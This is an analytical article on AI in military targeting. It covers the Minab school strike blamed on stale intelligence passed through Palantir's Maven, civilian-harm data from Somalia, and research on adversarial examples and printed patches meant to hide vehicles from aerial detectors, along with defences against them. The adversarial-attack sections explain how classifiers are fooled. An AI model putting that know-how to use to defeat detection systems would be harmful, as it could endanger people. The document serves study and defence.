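The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's parallel military, and its building had once been inside the compound. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall appeared between the school and the installation at some time from 2013 to 2016.

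*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed public account of what followed, a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Workers had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases continued to list the site as an IRGC facility.

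One analyst did record changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, and the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. The entry was also unlikely to get a second look by chance. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose data the strike relied on, had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles or to China and North Korea.

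Before the war, staff loaded the site into Maven with other candidate targets, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Target lists that had once taken hours to work on now took minutes. Some users at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. Bloomberg's sources could not say why those users expected this. Torpey also reports that the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

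CNN's sources gave an account that does not fit easily with this one. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, critical databases did contain warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that these alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, it is unclear why some users relied on Maven to flag old data. Perhaps the alerts were in a different program from the one those users worked in, or commanders had dismissed them before the list reached anyone else. Either way, the military could have known that the records were old.

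On 28 February, Tomahawk missiles hit the school during class hours. Counts of the dead differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure, which news agencies have reported in two versions. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a total of 168 people killed, most of them children. Cohen reports 168 children and 14 adults killed. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

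The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that a mistake based on old intelligence was "possible". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". An officer from outside Central Command submitted the Pentagon's own report to the command in April, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

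### Bad data, and software that passed it on

Officials' accounts of the strike on the school at Minab describe a false record, which people had written and failed to update, and software that processed it along with thousands of others. Early coverage asked whether AI had chosen the school, but none of these accounts describes a detector labelling a picture of a playground as a barracks. Strictly speaking, this is not distribution shift, in which a model's input is accurate but unfamiliar. The input at Minab was familiar but wrong, so even a model that made no errors could have ranked it highly.

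In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign blame those who study satellite photographs and build target lists. The article also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Other reporting is consistent with its account of where the error began, including a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

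The claim about what AI would have done is harder to assess. Vision software is suited to comparing a 2013 image with a 2018 one and detecting a new wall and a soccer pitch. But nobody has published a test of how often such software recognises a school that occupies a former military building beside a working base. A model trained on ordinary schools might well do badly on one like that. The US military already had many kinds of software in February 2026, but either it had not given any of it this task or it had not acted on the result.

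Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The public evidence also suggests that Maven did not malfunction. People familiar with the company's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, though the contracts alone don't settle who is legally responsible. But software that works as intended can still be badly designed. Maven recommended a target for the first day of a war using evidence that was years old, and the age of that evidence affected the recommendation too little or not at all.

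A program can flag an old record without machine learning by subtracting the date of the last confirmed image from today's date. But most old records are still correct. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 targets trigger an age warning, and that civilians have moved into two of the 300. A planner who dismisses every warning will be right 298 times, and will probably stop reading them. Checking all 300 means 150 checks for each wrong strike prevented. If an analyst needs an hour for each check, using recent images and a web search, saving one building like the school in Minab takes about four weeks of one person's work. Commanders under pressure to open a war with an overwhelming blow may have thought first about the delay these checks would cause.

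A warning that distinguished buildings that have changed from entries that are merely old would therefore be much more useful than a date check. The analyst's 2019 remarks contained this kind of information, and a link between two databases would have passed it on.

Several people with targeting experience see the failure as an old problem. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on precision warfare and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, and that the images and initial intelligence are supposed to be only a starting point. He called the attack a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards." American forces have also made catastrophic mistakes without modern AI. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed an overwhelmed crew.

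On this evidence, Maven mainly changed how much time and attention the record received at Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review intelligence, and that a design flaw can do outsized damage when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. An analyst who spent hours assembling a list by hand would have had more chances to look up the school, but might not have taken them, since analysts had left the entry uncorrected for about a decade. Experiments on over-reliance on software give some reason to worry about users who expect it to catch errors. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

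### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added open-source material, such as public websites and maps, and tightened its procedures for refreshing the information on a planned target before a strike is authorised. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

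These changes address what went wrong at Minab quite directly. Within months, Palantir added something like the check some users had imagined, which shows that it was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the company had a duty to build it earlier.

Maven's new checks can flag an entry but can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so the entry stays wrong at its source until a person changes it, and other programs can go on using it. The checks will also make errors, at rates the Pentagon hasn't published. The statement that they "caught some anomalies" doesn't include how many they missed. To estimate that, the military could add known errors to a practice list, such as 50 schools and clinics deliberately mislabelled as barracks, and see how many the system flags. If it flagged 45, planners would know that the feature is useful but can't replace a fresh review.

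A model that judges whether a building is civilian is also exposed to ordinary distribution shift. In peacetime, playground markings are a good clue to civilian use. Once a war starts, schools close and displaced families move into offices, warehouses and perhaps empty barracks. A model trained on peacetime patterns may treat the absence of children in a schoolyard as evidence that the building is no longer a school.

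### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, and the number of strikes in Iran makes it hard to say whether Maven raised or lowered the rate of such mistakes. The best-known attempt to compare strikes before and after Maven looks at Somalia, where the US had fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab with raids and drone strikes for about a decade. Manson's book *Project Maven* revealed that Maven's detectors arrived at Somalia's Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. Shabibi split Airwars's records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, which go back to 2007, at that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

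| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

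The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference this large more than a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike vary even more, since one strike can kill a dozen people.

A bigger obstacle to judging Maven's effect is that the rules of engagement changed in the same year. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Looser rules would likely increase the number of strikes, and probably the harm per strike, even without new software.

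A hypothetical example shows why the two causes can't be separated using the counts. Suppose the new rules alone would have raised deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.69, and Maven then reduced them by a quarter. Airwars would have recorded 0.52, and the software would have saved about 26 lives over two years. Airwars would also have recorded 0.52 if the rules had no effect and Maven raised deaths per strike by a third, in which case the software would have caused about 20 additional deaths over the same period.

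To distinguish them, an investigator would need to know which strikes used Maven, which the military keeps secret. With those records, the investigator could compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and against similar targets. The comparison could still mislead, because commanders might turn to Maven in the most confusing situations, where civilians are at greater risk anyway.

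The investigation acknowledges much of this, naming other factors besides Maven and saying that drawing significant conclusions about the role of AI is "nigh impossible". Its finding of no evidence that Maven reduced harm is therefore sound. The Airwars headline, "Introduction of AI to U.S. targeting saw increased civilian harm", gets the sequence right but will leave many readers thinking that AI caused the increase. The figures do make it harder to argue that the programme made the campaign in Somalia safer, because deaths per strike rose. They would have had to fall by 58% for the total to stay at 25 deaths despite 153 strikes.

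### The vehicle at Barisha

The 2019 strike near Barisha, which killed two friends of a farm worker named Barakat, is one of the few in which a specific detection can be linked to specific deaths. The American raid targeted Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the surveillance was trained on his compound, about 300 metres from Barakat and his friends. According to Shabibi, the human observers had missed the men's vehicle before Maven detected it.

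The software apparently detected the vehicle correctly. If Barakat's account of who was inside is right, the mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat. A more accurate vehicle detector would not prevent that. It would find more vehicles, including more that belong to farm workers, and a commander in the middle of a raid would have to decide within seconds whether each one was a threat.

The men might have lived if Maven had missed them, but the observers might also have spotted the vehicle a moment later. If Maven had missed a car that really was full of fighters, they could have reached the raid unseen, and the soldiers would have considered this a serious failure. The public didn't learn of Maven's involvement until Manson's book came out in 2026.

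### How the same tools could spare civilians

The argument that such tools can reduce harm starts from the fact that people already make these mistakes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that in his experience such casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software could check some of these assumptions with little effort. It can compare each planned target with recent satellite images, search school directories, hospital lists and maps in the local language, and look through every connected database for a remark like the one from 2019. Analysts can do all of this too, but they can't do it for 1,000 buildings in a week.

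Detectors can also help just before an attack. A program that detects a vehicle 300 metres from a raid could also detect a bus approaching a bridge that a missile is about to hit, and somebody could divert the missile or wait. A false alarm in this case delays or cancels a strike, so the army can set the threshold low. Although a low threshold puts more civilians on the list when the program is searching for targets, it protects more of them when the program is searching for civilians, unless it produces so many warnings that commanders begin to ignore them.

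Speed could serve the same purpose. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, an army could assign 200 of the others to checking and still save a great deal of labour. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon instead cut its civilian-harm teams while making Maven central to its operations. It used the time saved to strike more targets sooner. Even the military benefit of this is uncertain. O'Connor cites a report that by July, Cooper was telling Washington the target list was mostly exhausted, while Iran continued to attack American forces.

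Lewis expects little improvement unless armies ask for it. He said they rarely request features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. If AI only copies existing military tasks, it can make the same errors faster. The features that Palantir added after Minab suggest that asking works.

He also thinks that whether anyone checks the result of a strike matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. The US military's procedure for this is a three-phase battle damage assessment. According to Cohen's sources, the first two phases on Minab were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. In the third phase, analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. This phase almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but as of early July, Central Command had not ordered it. A US official said the separate inquiry was meant to replace it, while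 one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at once. Central Command restricted the interviews from that inquiry to a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

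## Altering what the classifier sees

An opponent can deliberately cause errors by changing the scene in front of the camera or the image that reaches the classifier. The altered photograph of Healy Hall that a classifier labelled "triceratops" is an adversarial example, an input changed to make a model get it wrong. Such attacks work extremely well when the attacker can edit the image file. Researchers disagree about whether printed patterns can hide a vehicle from an aircraft, and their field tests have been small.

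### How small changes add up

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase it. Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. He looks for the change d that

maximises L(f(x + d), y), where no pixel value changes by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the altered image looking almost the same to a person. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks of this kind with ε set at 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

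A very small classifier shows why the changes can be so slight. Suppose it measures three features of a vehicle, a, b and c, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

z = 4a − 3b + 5c − 3

Here z is the gap between the raw numbers for "launcher" and "other vehicle", so the score for "launcher" is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A launcher with features 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 gets z = 1.0 and a score of 0.73. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1. If he lowers only c, which has the largest weight, z falls to 0.5 and the classifier still labels the vehicle a launcher. If he lowers a and c and raises b, z falls by 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2 to −0.2. The score is then 0.45, and the classifier wrongly labels the launcher "other vehicle".

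An attacker can lower z by at most ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs, and that sum grows with the number of features. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a linear classifier gives each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes every value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 to lower z, then z falls by about 15. That is enough to reduce a score of 0.9997 to below 0.001. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move z by about 0.04. A classifier can therefore tolerate random camera noise and still fail on an altered image that people can hardly tell from the original.

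In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so no pixel has a fixed weight. An attacker who has the parameters can still calculate the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny change in each pixel, and then move every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one such step fooled ResNet-50, a common network, on 49.2% of the images. Ten smaller steps, with the gradient recalculated after each, fooled it on 99.6%.

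### Attacks made on a different model

An army will presumably keep its model's parameters secret, but an attacker can train or download a substitute, design the attack on that, and hope that it also works on the real model. Researchers call this transfer, and it can succeed because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to rely on similar patterns.

The three-feature example shows when an attack on one classifier also works on another. The same change would lower the score of a second classifier, with weights 3, −2 and 6, by 1.1, because its weights have the same signs as the first's. It would lower the score of a third, with weights 5, 2 and 3, by only 0.6, because raising b now counts in favour of "launcher". If both scores began at z = 1.0, the attack would fool only the second classifier.

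Transfer between real networks is similarly uneven. The ten-step attack that fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images fooled VGG-16, another network of the same broad family, on 36.5%. It fooled ViT, which has a quite different internal design, on 7.5%. The cruder one-step attack did better against both, at 54.6% and 11.9%, probably because the ten-step version exploits quirks that only ResNet-50 has. Newer methods transfer much better. One fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images, VGG-16 on 84.6% and ViT on 46.3%. Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection, but an attacker who can't query the model can't know beforehand whether an attack will work.

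In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to measure how much the Pentagon gains by keeping its classifiers secret. They trained a simple classifier that sorted tiny pictures into ten categories with 73% accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%. Random guessing would give 10%. The second attacker developed the attack on a substitute model trained on pictures very similar to the original's, which the researchers suggest may explain why the attack transferred so easily. An attacker would find it harder to imitate a classified collection of drone footage.

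In all of these tests the attacker edits the pixels directly. As Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, an attacker would have to break into the network that carries a drone's video to do this, and once inside could probably do worse things than alter a few pixels. A more realistic attacker changes what is on the ground.

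### From the screen to the roof of a car

Nobody can repaint every pixel of a landscape, but a driver can lay a printed sheet on a roof. An adversarial patch confines the change to a small area and drops the limit on how much that area may change. It also has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. So the attacker looks for the pattern P that

minimises the average score for "vehicle" over many scenes and viewing conditions, with P in each scene

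This requirement makes the attack much weaker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested simulated patterns on a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle instead of drawing a box around it. When they made a separate pattern for each image, the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the pattern. When they used a single pattern for all vehicles and views, it lost 6.5%.

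Printing removes some of the pattern's colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, and the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the ones they had specified. Restricting the pattern to printable colours weakened the attack against some models and strengthened it against others.

A camera captures less of a decal's detail from farther away. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, the resolution the patterns were designed for, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels across, and detail much finer than a pixel is lost. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same decal is less than seven pixels across. One simulated decal, tested against a segmentation model whose parameters the attacker knew, succeeded on 69% of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres up but on under 4% from 50 to 63 metres.

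The decal's success also depends on the viewing angle. A flat roof seen from 60 degrees off the vertical appears half as deep, and so does the pattern on it. The simulated decal succeeded 29% of the time within 10 degrees of the vertical and never beyond 60 degrees. Sun glare, shade and dust alter the pattern's colours too. The attacker controls neither the weather nor the drone's route, and if he has had to guess the target model, the decal also loses any effect that doesn't transfer to the real one.

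### Tests on aircraft, a Jeep and parked cars

Military interest in such patterns is several years old. In 2020, a team that included members of the Dutch defence ministry pasted patterns onto aircraft in overhead images (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*). One pattern was a tenth as wide and a tenth as tall as the box around the plane. It reduced the detector's average precision, a measure that combines missed aircraft and false alarms, to 37.8%, while random noise of the same size left it at 94%. A larger pattern reduced it to 5.6%, but noise of that size alone reduced it to 52.3%. The team expected a printed version to have a similar effect but did not test one. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), researchers in much of the early work on aerial images also tried their patches only on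 a computer.

In the RAND team's digital tests, patches reduced the detection rate of all three detectors to nearly zero. The team then tested printed patches in the Californian desert, attaching some to a Jeep, laying others along its route, and filming it with a drone from as high as 400 feet (about 120 metres). At about 100 feet, the patches confused the detectors somewhat. In one example, two boxes appeared on the Jeep instead of one, so an analyst would still have looked at it. Above roughly 100 feet, the patches had no effect because the camera could no longer resolve them.

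Hartnett and colleagues call the printed patches "entirely ineffective", which is slightly stronger than the RAND report's account. All five also worked on that report, and the two papers apparently describe the same trial, so the papers should count as one piece of evidence. Hartnett and colleagues caution that they judged some results by eye and did not systematically search the possible settings.

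The attackers knew the detectors completely, but they had designed the patches on three older sets of overhead images, two of them mostly of towns, rather than on footage of the test site. This put the attack at a disadvantage, because distribution shift weakens attacks as well as detectors. The detectors were also poorly matched to the test. None had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

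Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector could track a moving vehicle on video even if a patch hid it in 99% of frames, because at 30 frames a second the detector would still find it every 3.3 seconds on average. They acknowledge that this calculation assumes errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer. The argument is stronger for a circling drone, because its viewing angle keeps changing.

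Attacks tested on digital images have continued to produce strong results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, inserted patterned strips around cars in overhead images and reduced the detector's score by 85.5% on average, compared with about 21% for random strips of the same size. They also report that outdoors, patterns on the roof work better than strips, the reverse of the digital result. But they credit their table of outdoor results to Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, and repeat that paper's figures, so the two papers provide only one field test.

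Du and colleagues' test is the best evidence for the attack among these studies. They put printed sheets on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from a building 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. In the side street, the sheets reduced the detector's average score for the cars by 66% to 80%. In the car park, the score fell by 79% for a blue car, 49% for a grey one and 25% for a white one. Strips on the ground around the cars, which had worked best in digital tests, reduced the score by 57% for one car and 25% for another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work less well when they are slightly out of position, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car.

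The outdoor test did not compare the optimised pattern with an ordinary printed sheet. In the computer test, random patterns on the roof reduced scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. If random patterns had done the same outdoors, the optimised pattern would have reduced scores much further in the street, but in the car park it would have reduced them further only for the blue car.

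A lower score also doesn't always hide a car. If a car originally scored 0.9, a 25% reduction leaves about 0.67, still above a threshold of 0.5, while a 79% reduction leaves 0.19. The white car in the car park would probably still have been shown to an analyst.

*Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that patterns placed around a target, without covering it, work in real scenes and transfer well between detectors. This seems inconsistent with the weak results for strips in the side street, although the patterns and detectors differed.

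### Zero successes in 21 attempts

The most careful comparison with ordinary objects is in the September 2026 work by Shrestha and colleagues, who tested every optimised decal against a control, an ordinary design of the same size in the same place. In simulation, the optimised decals made four detectors miss between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles they had found before, compared with between 1.1% and 4.9% for the controls. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore came from having any design on the roof, since the optimised pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points to the loss.

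Segmentation models were often easier to fool, and the optimised decal added almost 60 points against one of them. That model had cleanly located only 27% of the vehicles to begin with, so the figure applies to a minority of them.

They then printed a decal, applied it to two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each vehicle with and without it from positions that imitated a drone's view. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. In those 21 pairs, the detector found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the decal.

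If a decal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

probability of 21 failures in a row = (1 − p)^21

If the true success rate in these conditions were 13.3%, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be 5%, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most 13.3%. Their simulation had given 12.1% for views from nearly overhead, and at that rate 21 straight failures would still happen about 7% of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish a decal that works one time in eight from one that never works. They estimate that reliably distinguishing the simulated rate from zero would take on the order of 100 usable pairs.

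The bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If attempts from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to seven independent trials, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 35%.

Three pairs fell outside the range because the camera was too close. The detector had found the vehicle in two of them, and in one of those the decal worked, cutting the score from 0.57 to 0.36. The researchers reasonably excluded this pair because of the simulated height, and one success is weak evidence about the success rate. Still, the result fits the idea that patterns work when the camera can see them clearly. The researchers also warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, where paint, light and the drone's movement differ.

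The value of a 12% success rate depends on the attacker. It would hardly help someone hiding one launcher from a drone that passes over every hour. An army hiding 80 launchers from a satellite that takes one picture before an attack might save about ten of them.

### Why the results disagree

The tests differed in ways that probably explain much of the disagreement.

| Test | What the camera saw | Where the pattern came from | What counted as an effect |
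|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Real cars from 40 and 60 metres | Images of the same street and car park | A lower average score |
| Zhang and colleagues, Hartnett and colleagues | A Jeep from up to about 120 metres | Images of other places | A failure to locate the Jeep, judged partly by eye |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Model vehicles, as if from 21 to 49 metres | A simulated city | The detector losing the vehicle |

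The most effective pattern was made for the place where the researchers used it. They knew the street, the height, the camera position and the detector. An attacker defending a fixed site might learn some of this, such as how the site looks from above, but is unlikely to know all of it.

Whether a pattern works depends on how many pixels it spans in the image, which varies with the lens, the resolution and the size of the sheet as well as the distance. Height alone therefore does not explain why sheets on roofs worked from 60 metres in the car park while the patches on the Jeep failed above about 30 metres. A better camera could make a patch more effective, because the pattern can mislead the detector only if the camera captures it.

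The choice of measure also makes the papers look further apart than they are. A 25% fall in score counts as an effect in the car park test, but would usually count as a failed attack in a test of whether the detector missed the vehicle. So Du and colleagues, who describe what a well-informed attacker can do at short range, can reasonably call such attacks a realistic threat. Hartnett and colleagues, who describe what happened when conditions changed, can also reasonably say that the danger may be overstated.

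None of these tests used a military detector. Most of the detectors were published designs that are now several years old, and newer ones could be easier or harder to fool. The evidence doesn't show that an opponent could hide a column of vehicles from a detector, but it does justify testing a detector against printed patterns before relying on it, as part of the defences an army would need anyway.

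### Hiding a launcher and disguising a bus

All of these field tests tried to hide something, which means causing a false negative. To make a civilian bus look like a launcher, an enemy needs one particular wrong answer. If t is the category he wants, he looks for the change d that

minimises L(f(x + d), t), with the same limit on d

Making a classifier pick a specific wrong category is usually harder than making it pick any wrong one. Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps for attacks aimed at a chosen category, compared with 10 for the others.

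At close range, a pattern can make a classifier mistake a harmless object for a weapon. Zhang and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which a vision program classified a 3D-printed turtle with a special pattern as a rifle, but they expressly left decoys and false positives out of their own study. Hartnett and colleagues include both hiding objects and causing false identifications in their threat model, but their conclusions concern the failure of patches in general. The closest military example is the reverse case, earlier research mentioned by Adhikari and colleagues in which patterns made an image classifier label a warship as civilian. Overall, these studies provide mixed evidence on hiding vehicles from the air and no field evidence on whether a civilian vehicle can be made to look military from the air, and the lack of tests is not a good reason to assume it can't.

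The two attacks also differ in how likely an analyst is to catch them. Analysts who review only flagged images never see a hidden launcher, but they do see a disguised bus and may notice the strange sheet on its roof. The disguise is dangerous mainly when the picture is poor, when the analyst has only seconds, or when a weapon selects its own targets. The victims would be the passengers, who might not know that anyone has put a pattern on their bus.

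An enemy could also use false positives to waste the analysts' time. In the earlier hypothetical example, 90 of the 135 flagged vehicles were launchers. If the enemy spreads 200 printed decoys across the area and half of them fool the detector, the list grows to 235 and precision falls from 67% to 38%. The analysts then have 100 more images to reject, and may begin to ignore the detector altogether. But unlike a hidden launcher, each decoy they find gives them an example they can use to improve the detector.

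### Nets, paint and dummy tanks

Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack matters only where the attacker has no easier method that works as well. They give the example of someone who wants to keep a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign. He could design a special pattern and stick it on the sign, but he could also throw a plastic sheet over the sign or knock it down.

Ordinary concealment and decoys have several advantages over adversarial patches. A barn or a thick tarpaulin hides a launcher from people and from every image classifier, and using one requires no knowledge of machine learning. An army that wants false positives can build a dummy tank that looks real from several sides, can fool the analyst as well as the detector, and still works after the enemy replaces its software. A flat patch on a vehicle's roof has none of these advantages, and it doesn't fool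 a radar or a receiver that picks up the vehicle's radio.

Patches would also have to be very large. The RAND researchers think they might need to be at least the size of football fields to work at the distances at which military aircraft and satellites operate. Patches that size could not be used on moving vehicles, only at fixed sites, where an opponent would have many opportunities to notice the colourful pattern.

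RAND's most direct comparison between a sophisticated attack and ordinary methods used sound recordings. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that identifies speakers, which has uses in surveillance, and found that it was right on 82% of Mandarin voice clips. Adding an optimised disturbance too faint for people to notice reduced its accuracy to 70%, adding plain static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the optimised attack, which they had designed against a transcription program rather than this one, but the cruder methods needed no knowledge of either program.

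Radar gave a similar result, at least in simulation. A cheap metal reflector placed on a vehicle shows up as a bright spot, and adding such spots to radar images reduced a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. A bright spot can also draw attention to the place someone wanted to hide.

The case for patches is strongest for large objects in the open. Adhikari and colleagues observe that an aircraft is difficult to cover quickly and that its outline can still show through a net. A pattern covering a small part of the aircraft would be much more convenient if it worked outdoors. Their more muted pattern, which people would be less likely to notice, lost much of its effect even in computer tests.

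An army that is going to put a printed cover on an aircraft anyway might pay little more for an optimised design than for an ordinary one, and even a gain of two or three percentage points could be worth having. A fair test would compare an optimised cover with an ordinary one of the same size and similar colours, on the same aircraft, filmed from the heights at which real drones fly.

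## Defences against altered inputs

Developers can prepare a detector for printed patterns or altered images by training it on altered images, adding noise to each picture before classifying it, blurring areas that look suspicious, or checking the camera's data against a second sensor's. These defences help against particular kinds of alteration, but many other defences failed once an attacker took account of how they worked.

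### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make. It looks for the parameters θ that

minimises the average of [ max over d of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ], where no pixel value changes by more than ε

Mathematicians call this a min-max problem, because the developers minimise what the attacker maximises. Nobody can find the true maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it by attacking the current model with a few gradient steps. They then adjust the parameters using the altered images and their correct labels, and attack the adjusted model. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training requires roughly eleven times as much computation.

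Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a feature averages 0.6 for launchers and 0.5 for other vehicles, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1 either way. He can then make it average 0.5 for launchers and 0.6 for other vehicles, so a model trained on his images learns to give the feature little weight. Because the feature does help identify launchers in unaltered images, the model now makes some mistakes on them that it would otherwise have avoided.

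Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, applied the method to synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes in any light or weather. They allowed changes of up to 8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255. On a standard set of ten kinds of ground vehicle, their three adversarially trained networks scored as follows:

| Network | Correct, unaltered images | Correct, under attack |
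|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% |

Choosing between Attn-CNN and Two-Stream requires a guess about how many images the enemy will alter. Attn-CNN makes fewer mistakes overall if the enemy alters less than about a quarter of them, and Two-Stream makes fewer if the enemy alters more. On a set of ships with only 500 training images, Attn-CNN classified 54.5% of images correctly without an attack and 42.4% with one. An army using that ship classifier should probably worry first about its ordinary errors, which outnumber those the attack adds.

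The attack in these tests edits the finished radar image, which an enemy on the ground can't do. An enemy could set out metal reflectors, so the RAND simulation in which retraining restored a detector's performance against reflectors is closer to real conditions. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also made the models need fewer computing resources, which matters on a small satellite. Shrinking AlexNet to about an eighteenth of its size reduced its accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points.

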